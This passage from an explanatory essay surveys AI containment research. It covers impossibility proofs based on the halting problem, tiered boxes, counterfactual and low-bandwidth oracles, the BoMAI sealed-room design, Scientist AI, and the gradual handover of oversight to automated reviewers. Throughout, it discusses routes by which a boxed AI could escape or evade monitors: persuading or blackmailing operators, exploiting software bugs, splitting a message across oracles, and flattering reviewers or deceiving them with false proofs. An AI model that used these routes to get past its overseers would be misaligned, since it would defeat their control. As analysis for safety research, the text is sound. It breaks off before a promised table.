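All of this would matter less if the gatekeeper could test automatically for harm instead of relying on what the system says. Some researchers think they can prove that no such test exists. According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky says he has only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy wants a mathematical proof, and the best-known attempt at one for containment is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

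The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. The answer is often easy to find, as with a program that prints one word and stops or one that counts upward forever. Other cases are very hard. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it stops means proving or disproving the conjecture.

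Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever." The procedure would be wrong about this program either way, so it could not be right about every program.

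Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem.

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker called Harm. Given any program R and its input D, it answers TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not, and it always answers in a finite time.
2. Pick any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program called HaltHarm with two instructions: first run T on I, sealed off from the world, and then do something that harms people.
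4. If T stops, HaltHarm moves on to its second instruction and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
5. So Harm answers TRUE about HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so there is no perfect checker.

In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I. The contradiction comes from assuming that a checker could always judge HaltHarm correctly without running it, so the proof doesn't require anyone to run it.

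Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, as a general-purpose computer can, and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. Containing the machine would then require judging every program it might run, which no checker can do. Co-author Iyad Rahwan says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, people waiting for the containment program's verdict might not know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

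### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, and its core is much older than the debate about boxes. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same obstacle applies to any property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion the press had drawn from it. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

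Alfonseca and colleagues say much the same in their discussion. They note that nobody can prove in general that launching a smartphone app will not set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They also accept that approximate methods might make a harm checker's error rate as low as anyone likes, though never zero. But they doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence.

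To show how hard such questions get even for tiny programs, they pointed to the busy beaver problem, which asks how much a machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. For five states, about 40 machines had resisted every attempt to show whether they ran forever. In 2024 an online collaboration completed a proof that settled the five-state case. The general problem is undecidable, but people keep solving instances of it, so the example now counts against their argument.

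A checker may also decline to decide, letting a program run only if it can prove the program harmless. It will never pass a harmful program, though it will block some harmless ones, and Turing's and Rice's results don't rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition. They call a machine containable only if some strategy both stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The computer under a dozen meters of concrete is therefore not contained in their sense, because the concrete also blocks its harmless actions. Nor would a system be contained under a rule they quote from Yampolskiy, that nobody should ever let an AI out "regardless of circumstances." They have proved that harmful actions cannot be perfectly sorted from harmless ones, but not that a barrier blocking both must fail.

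How people build a system affects how much usefulness it would lose to a cautious checker. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the same theorem and conclude that developers should assemble systems from parts with proven properties. They also describe a filter in which a judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The filter works for any model that is certain to stop, including an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of operations for each answer. An agent that runs the model in a loop might never stop, so they would add a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps.

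This is a real guarantee, but it depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. For a superintelligence, this is the same difficulty Alice faces. The judge would have to predict the effects of a design that no person understands, or reject every such design and give up most of the benefit.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions suit a machine that schedules trains, but not one that is supposed to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER is right that this is possible in principle, but developers already let their systems run all kinds of code.

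Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to close these loopholes in the newest version of the impossibility argument, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search. That search may be infeasible in practice, as it is in chess, which has a finite number of positions but far too many for any computer to check. A system that rewrites itself is a harder problem, because a certificate for today's version does not cover tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

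That conclusion goes further than the theorem. The theorem covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that accepts a rewrite only with a proof that safety survives it falls outside the theorem, and under that rule a safe system stays safe. (Whether anyone could find such proofs for a large neural network is another matter.)

The reasoning also has a gap, which is visible in the paper's own example. In it, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every possible input, and the rewrite cuts the program down until it can answer one input at most. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore predict with certainty that the next one will not be. The undecidable part was whether the present version is safe. For some other rules the prediction is impossible, so the worry about self-modification still holds in some cases, but not for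 every system that changes. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the argument does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Much of the pessimism in this literature comes from a strict standard of success. Sawsan Haider, for example, argues that complete control over advanced AI is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People don't have that much control even over dogs. Yampolskiy better justifies demanding certainty by arguing that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But if people could make the error rate as small as they liked, they could in theory make the risk smaller than others they already live with. Nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, and the theorems don't show whether it is possible.

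They also don't help find a threshold of control, because the proof doesn't depend on intelligence. The program T can be as simple as anyone likes, and HaltHarm is two lines long. The only thing the proof assumes about a superintelligence is that it can run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber can do that, and a 1980s home computer could too, given enough memory.

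## The view that a box holds up to some level of capability

The impossibility proof applies to a home computer as much as to a superintelligence, but many people who design boxes think a system's capability matters a great deal. They accept that a superintelligence might get out of any useful box. They hope that developers will have weaker systems first, that a box can hold those, and that work done inside it will make later systems safe enough to run without one.

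Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (the same Yampolskiy who doubts that confinement can last) begin *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) with the problem that developers must test a new system to learn what it can do and what it aims at, but the tests may be dangerous if the system is as capable as a person. Their example is a system trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them do things its designers never intended, including setting an otherwise unattainable score. A capable system might find the same bugs, discover that the computer running the game can store an even larger number, and work its way out of one program after another. It would not need to want freedom, because each step would raise its score.

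Babcock and colleagues would therefore use a tighter box for a system that might be more intelligent. Past some level, they would not let an untrusted system hold two-way conversations, since it might persuade or trick an operator into letting it out. Past a higher level, they would have staff handle even log files and performance figures with great care. A system that can only leave a log cannot adjust its wording to the reader's replies, but what it writes could still influence the reader. They do not say where either level lies. Their evidence that conversation is dangerous comes partly from the AI-box games. They also want the container to hold against a system much more intelligent than its developers expected, because the developers find out how intelligent it is only by testing it.

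A stronger box does more to hinder a system's development, performance or usefulness. Babcock and colleagues call a measure light if it takes about as much work as developing and using a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises the system's performance or development, and heavy if it severely limits performance, development or usefulness. An off switch within easy reach is a light measure, while limiting the output to a few multiple-choice answers is a heavy one that they think would stop a system from talking its way out. They judged light measures enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for a system that had shown it could improve itself.

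In a sequel, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy agree with Vinge that a box is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to develop systems with two properties. One is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and promotes it. The other is corrigibility, in which it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both would not need a box, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first try. The box therefore has to hold only during testing, which is much easier than holding a superintelligence forever.

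Even that is hard, because every major sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues looked up in a public database of software flaws had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They propose nesting several different barriers and adding alarms, so that staff can shut the system down after it breaks one barrier and before it breaks the next. In the previous section's arithmetic, the barriers lower p, the chance that an attempt leads to release, and the alarms raise q, the chance that it leads to a shutdown.

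### A safe operating level

The most explicit claim that there is a safe level compares AI to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. Operators can keep this chain reaction steady because a small share of the neutrons come out late, which slows the reaction enough for people and machines to control it. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests that AI has a similar "safe operation threshold", below which a system is useful but cannot break its containment from inside. The main purpose of the box would then be to stop the system from improving itself past that threshold.

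Turchin puts the safe level at roughly the ability of ten people working together and estimates that a system above the level of a thousand people could break most defenses. He admits the figure of ten is an intuition, based on how many people a boss usually manages in a small organization.

The comparison with a reactor is limited because operators can count neutrons and physicists know at what point the reaction will run away, but nobody has such an instrument for AI. Turchin tries IQ as a scale. He thinks people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without risking a takeover, but could not safely run one with an IQ of 1,000 even once, though he grants that IQ does not really extend that far. In his view, the danger comes from a combination of particular skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving, and more of one can make up for less of another. If he is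 right, no single number marks the safe level. A system could pass that level by learning to program well, or because somebody connected it to dangerous equipment, while its score on a general test stayed the same.

Turchin would also limit how often people use the most capable systems. A self-driving car makes billions of decisions and has to get nearly all of them right, but a laboratory might need only a thousand answers from an oracle. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all thousand safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. (A 10 percent risk of catastrophe is still far more than anyone would accept from a power station.)

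He makes a similar calculation for barriers. Thirty independent measures that each fail 90 percent of the time would all fail only about 4 percent of the time. But if that were the risk on every use, the chance of at least one complete failure would reach about one half after 16 uses.

The calculation also depends heavily on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose that four barriers each fail one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that the system is clever enough to defeat all four, the total risk is slightly over 1 percent, about a hundred times as high. Turchin acknowledges that a powerful enough agent could get through every stage. He offers his measures as a way to keep a human-level system from becoming superintelligent and does not expect them to contain a superintelligence.

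They would also miss some kinds of harm from a weaker system. Turchin takes an example from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI system changes the composition of toothpaste to slowly lower human fertility and so relieve pressure on the environment. An alarm for attempted escapes would not go off, because the system never tries to leave.

### Oracles that gain nothing by escaping

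The barriers discussed so far are meant for a system that may be trying to get out. Designers can also try to build a system that would gain nothing by getting out. Most of the work on this concerns oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) find that even an oracle is very difficult to control. It could pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give advice that eventually leads to its release.

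Restricting a system to answering questions does not change its goals either. Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful system without human values would be very frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". For example, it might have a reason to take over more computers to answer them better.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get it released, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. With ordinary scoring, the oracle would always choose an output that would get it released. They propose two designs in which it would not.

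The first, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. After each answer, a random mechanism decides whether to erase it, which happens rarely. If it erases the answer, no person ever sees it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

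R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the score for accuracy, and I_E equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S must be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest expected score by giving its honest expectation of F.

Suppose people ask what a company's share price will be in three months. The mechanism erases one answer in 100, and the score is 1,000 minus the square of the error. If nobody reads a forecast, the price will be 90 or 110 with equal probability. Publishing a forecast of 100 would not change those odds, but publishing a forecast of 120 would set off enough buying to drive the price to exactly 120.

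| Answer | Average score if nobody reads it | Average score if people read it | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.01 × 900 = 9 |
| 120 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 |

An oracle scored on its published answers would do best to forecast 120 and so make it come true, whereas the counterfactual oracle does best to forecast 100. The counterfactual oracle also gains nothing from an answer that would persuade a reader to open the box. If people read the answer, the reward is already fixed at zero, and if they don't, the answer scores poorly as a forecast.

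Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no one read its forecasts.

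People asking about dangers may want a counterfactual oracle's predictions, because it can predict the disaster that would follow if nobody heard about it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning turns out false because somebody acted on it. An oracle rewarded when its published predictions come true therefore has a reason to avoid such warnings.

This design limits people to questions that an automatic system can score. For example, an oracle will give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. If the mechanism erases one oracle's answer, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so at a rate of one in 100 it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000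 training examples.

The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* partly avoids this problem because the erasure happens only in the system's planning. The system works out its answer for an imaginary world in which nobody will read it, but in the real world people read every answer. The drawback is that there are no real erasures to use as a test of whether the system has imagined that world correctly.

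If the assumptions hold, the counterfactual oracle does not become dangerous at any level of capability, because more intelligence only makes it better at earning the same reward. But two of the assumptions are hard to meet. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and the oracle must pursue only this reward. Developers choose the reward used in training, but the trained system may not pursue it.

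### A channel that people can measure

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, depends less on the system's goals because it limits what the system can send. People write a list of permissible answers, and the oracle picks one. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

| What the oracle may send | Options | Bits |
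|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One item from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 |
| One typed character | About 100 | About 6.6 |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| A message of 280 typed characters | About 100²⁸⁰ | About 1,860 |

The number of bits the oracle conveys depends on how many items it can choose from, not on how long they are. If it picks one of 1,024 research proposals written by people, it contributes only ten bits, even if each proposal runs to a hundred pages. It cannot add a word of its own, so it has hardly any room for persuasion. It can still do harm if one of the proposals would lead to a disaster that its writers did not foresee, because ten bits are enough to pick that proposal.

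People read these answers, so self-fulfilling predictions are a problem again. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. They also show how to score answers to questions that have no obvious test. For example, if people want to know which research project is most likely to succeed, they can fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

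Several channels that are each safe can be dangerous together. Suppose people trust any five-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can send half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both benefit if that message gets them released. To prevent this, people must check and reward each oracle's answer, and shut that oracle down, before they run the next. A single oracle that optimizes for rewards from future questions could also spread a dangerous message over several answers, so its reward must depend only on the present answer.

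The usual objection to such restrictions is that they leave the system with too few uses. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof. People might be able to build it safely, but "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world." This objection, like Yudkowsky's demand for a pivotal act, has much less force if people want only proofs, or a better choice among plans they wrote themselves.

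### A machine that earns its reward before the door opens

A fixed list rules out most of what people would want from a very capable system, including new ideas. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence", which lets the system write freely and tries to remove its reason for seeking power in the outside world.

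BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a system that receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to choose actions that bring more. A capable enough reinforcement learner could get the most reward by taking control of whatever provides it and neutralizing anyone who might interfere. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this as a malfunction, since it is the correct behavior for a system that maximizes reward. Instead, they change the circumstances so that it no longer pays:

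1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. These exchanges form episodes of limited length. BoMAI chooses each action to maximize its reward in the current episode only, which is why its designers call it myopic.
3. No information can leave the room while the door is shut.
4. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and every remaining exchange earns zero.
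5. So by the time BoMAI's actions can affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it cares about.

In an episode of 100 exchanges with an average reward of 0.5, BoMAI loses about 30 points if the operator leaves after the fortieth. It therefore has a reason to keep the door shut, unlike the machine in the original scenario, which tries to talk its gatekeeper into opening it.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch the room, where the operator would sit in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around each inner box. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer's memory is wiped and explosives destroy the whole structure. They believe a nation or a large company could afford it, and that the operator would run much less risk than a coal miner.

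The room makes influencing the outside world useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI still has to learn this. It considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards, and plans with the one it finds most probable. Two models may fit its whole experience equally well even though one treats the reward as the number the operator enters and the other treats it as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter later. If BoMAI planned with the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would tamper with the memory.

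To make BoMAI prefer the first kind of model, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells make the starting weight about a thousand times smaller if β is 1/2, and 10²⁰ times smaller if β is 1/100. They reason that a model needs more memory to keep track of the outside world during an episode than to treat it as frozen until the door opens.

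They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode bring about. Their safety theorem can be written as

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, BoMAI's world-model is always benign) = 1.

A severe enough memory penalty can reduce the risk of failure to any level people are willing to accept, however small, and BoMAI will then eventually settle on benign models permanently. A companion theorem shows that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over some episodes to help BoMAI explore, but does so less and less often.

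The proof of the safety theorem has three steps. First, with enough experience, the model that BoMAI chooses predicts accurately. Second, with a severe enough penalty, that model almost certainly eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. Third, if every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than that, the chosen model must be benign.

The last step rests on an unproven assumption about memory. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that did well on each of ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard. Larger tasks tended to need larger networks. A task with two variables needed a layer 20 units wide, and two tasks with 24 variables needed layers of 400 and 1,600 units. This supports the general idea, but the assumption is about a world and a larger world that contains it, and they found no data comparing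 the two.

The theorem also assumes that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. To ensure this, the paper includes so many models that BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can build it. The paper presents BoMAI as a theoretical guide to systems that people could build, much as the basic theory of game-playing came before programs that play chess well. But a practical approximation would need its own safety argument, because the theorem covers only the original.

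The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI will become safe, which matters if a single early mistake could be final. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible, but they call it "hand-waving".

### What can still go wrong inside the room

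Even if every assumption holds, the theorem does not protect the operator from manipulation. BoMAI's reward depends on the operator's judgment, so it is rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. If flattery or a false proof would earn a higher reward than an honest answer, BoMAI would use it.

Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error, since a deceived operator is not a catastrophe. If a convincing solution turned out to be faulty, a team of operators could ask BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against the next proposal, and so become better judges. This should work where mistakes come to light quickly and do limited damage. But the operator eventually leaves and acts on BoMAI's advice, as Alice does, and BoMAI has no reason to cause or prevent harm outside the box. If it designed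 a drug that impressed the operator but injured patients ten years later, it would already have received its reward.

They are more concerned that BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it received a high reward. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They answer that BoMAI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That would work, but it would mean discarding any useful work BoMAI did in that episode. The operator would also have to recognize the threat, and someone whom BoMAI has deceived may carry out a harmful plan without knowing it.

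In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter propose two variants that should make honesty more rewarding. In one, two systems in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. They hope that a false argument will seldom survive an intelligent opponent that gains from exposing it.

The other variant instead scores BoMAI on how well the operator can predict events. After reading BoMAI's text, the operator states the probability of some event, and BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happens. Suppose the operator begins at 50 percent, which would score −0.69 either way. If BoMAI's text raises this to 80 percent, the score improves to −0.22 if the event happens but falls to −1.61 if it does not. BoMAI therefore does well by leaving the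 operator better informed, which is close to a reward for rational persuasion. This variant still needs the box because without it, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the system would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with someone better at prediction.

### Scientist AI and the problem of rivals

BoMAI and the two oracles all pursue a reward, and their designers try to make that pursuit harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his co-authors, instead proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It would form theories to account for data and use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty.

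An ordinary oracle may have goals it could pursue better outside its box. Scientist AI is supposed to have none, so the first assumption of the AI-in-a-box scenario, that the system wants to get out, would be false. People would use it to speed up research, including research on AI safety. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The undecidability proof does not rule out such a guardrail, since it can also block actions whose safety is in doubt.

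However, a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action would most likely achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. The user would supply the goal, but the user and predictor together would act much like any other agent. Turchin likewise warns that AI tools tend to become agents, because agents are more effective. The safety of Scientist AI would therefore depend on its users as well as its design.

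It would also have to compete with agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* opens by observing that the leading companies are concentrating on agents that can plan and act across nearly all human tasks. The guardrail partly addresses this, since it could protect people from agents that others build despite the risks. But it would help only if those developers installed it and accepted its refusals, even when these cost them money.

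Turchin calls boxing a local solution, because a laboratory that holds its own system back may give the lead to a less careful laboratory. Every design in this section faces some version of this problem. Turchin estimates that a box with all his layers could take years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and that it might be obsolete as soon as it was finished. He thinks it would be more practical for countries to develop advanced AI together in a single long-term project, like the physics laboratory CERN.

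*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, by Babcock and colleagues, calls for containers that work with the software researchers already use, because a researcher who finds the box too restrictive may disable something essential to get around it. That is a good reason to develop light and medium measures, which developers could also adopt without losing much ground to rivals. But the designs with the strongest arguments for their safety, such as a fixed list of answers or a sealed room, are heavy ones. Turchin thinks a box might well hold the first human-level system, but that any kind of box will eventually fail if people run millions of systems for many years.

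## The view that people hand over control step by step

Some writers expect people to lose control of AI mostly through steps that are each sensible but that nobody can undo in the end. For example, a researcher who disables part of a box because it slows the work down gives the system more freedom without it having to ask.

### Letting a system out on purpose

Plans to box an AI depend on its developers wanting to keep it confined. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that one group achieves little by containing its AI if another group later releases one on purpose. If ten developers each have a 90 percent chance of keeping their system confined and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 percent. They probably won't decide independently, since the first release puts the other nine under pressure to follow.

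*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) lists five reasons why people might release a system voluntarily: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as a dying person's hope for a cure. Profit is the most worrying because it requires no unusual person or circumstances. A terrorist has to get hold of the system first, and a gatekeeper has to find a plea for freedom convincing, but companies routinely look for ways to save labor.

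A system can also gain control without leaving its box. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Unlike Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, who followed instructions she could not understand, these managers may understand the advice and even disagree with it. But if a decision fails, a manager has an excuse only if they followed the advice, so the corporation does what the system recommends.

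### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, gave the best-known argument that competition pushes people away from systems that only advise. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Branwen compared agents, which act on their own, with tools, which only give information to a person who then acts. Agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for a person. If two firms trade on the same predictions and one has an employee approve every trade, the other will usually get the better price. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on.

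Language models complicate the point about intelligence. They get much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no acting, so a very capable system can be only a tool. But the economic point still applies, because people could easily turn such a tool into an agent, as they could with Scientist AI.

RAND, a policy research institute, estimated the economic incentive to use AI agents with a growth model running from 2025 to 2045. In the model, an economy that embraced agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than one that limited AI to tools. The model assumes that people have solved the safety problems of agents, so the estimate leaves out the risk.

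Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same incentive to work against oversight. A company that insists on strict human oversight would be slower than rivals that give AI systems more authority, and perhaps too slow to survive. This is plausible for trading, where milliseconds matter, but much less so where law or custom requires the same check of every competitor. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot does most of the flying, because regulators require all of them to do so.

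### From approving every action to leaving review to another AI

Engineers described this handover long before language models existed. In 1978, while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person early enough to stop the action. At level 7, it does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level 8, it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9, only if the computer decides the person should know. At level 10, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

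Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) divide the range by the person's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Both scales can describe an agent that runs an online shop, editing the website, changing prices, writing to customers and deleting old records. The shop's owner might move from close supervision to very little in five stages.

At first, the owner approves every action before it takes effect, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The owner has seen everything the agent has done and only needs to undo mistakes they missed when approving actions.

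Approval is a weaker safeguard in practice, because people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were working on a test project and had less to lose than a shop owner. Still, the experiment suggests that a person can approve every action while knowing very little about what they have approved.

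The owner may next require approval only for risky actions, such as deleting records, and let the agent do the rest by itself. The owner then knows about the risky actions in advance and can look up the others in a log. This works well if somebody has sorted the actions correctly and the routine ones are easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, although Anthropic's own model classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests. But actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. For example, an agent might bankrupt the shop by changing ten thousand prices slightly in the same direction.

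People also draw the line between risky and routine actions loosely. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

At the next stage, the agent acts without prior approval, and the owner reads a random sample of the log each evening. The owner can estimate from the sample how common mistakes are, but can't locate most of them. If the owner reads 5 percent of the actions and the agent made one bad mistake, there is a 95 percent chance of missing it. If the agent made the same mistake 50 times, there is a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one instance. The owner can then search for the others and correct those that can still be undone, such as a wrong refund, but not a rude message that a customer has already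 read.

If the owner checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the agent's actions are bad. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still be taking nearly a hundred bad ones.

The owner may then stop reading samples and wait for alerts, for example when refunds exceed a daily limit. The owner now knows only about problems that somebody thought to measure. A lack of alerts may mean that all is well, that the alarm is broken, or that there is a problem nobody foresaw. The owner can still stop the agent, but only after an alert, and can undo the damage only by restoring a backup from before the problem began.

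Finally, the owner can have another AI system review the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made a version of this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated check blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

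The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users chose their mode, so some of that gap may come from differences between the users or their tasks.

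Anthropic sells the product, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to recognize. Even after Anthropic improved the check, attacks designed by an outside firm, Apollo Research, to get past it succeeded 7 percent of the time, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that each stage is more dangerous than the one before. A shop owner who switches from clicking "yes" all day to using a good automated reviewer has less formal control, but the shop is probably safer.

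The owner loses knowledge that does not depend on an AI system. The owner sees only what the reviewer passes on, which is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 9. If the agent and the reviewer come from the same company and learned from similar data, they may also share blind spots, so both barriers could fail together. The owner can replace a bad reviewer, but must first find out that it is bad, probably by going back to reading samples.

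### How many actions one person can check

The owner of a single shop agent could stay at the first stage forever. Someone with many agents cannot, and simple arithmetic shows how soon the limit comes. Suppose that each agent takes a actions an hour, that there are n agents, and that one check takes s seconds. A person who does nothing else can check

min(1, 3600 / (s × a × n))

of the actions. The table assumes one action a minute for each agent. Its last column uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible.

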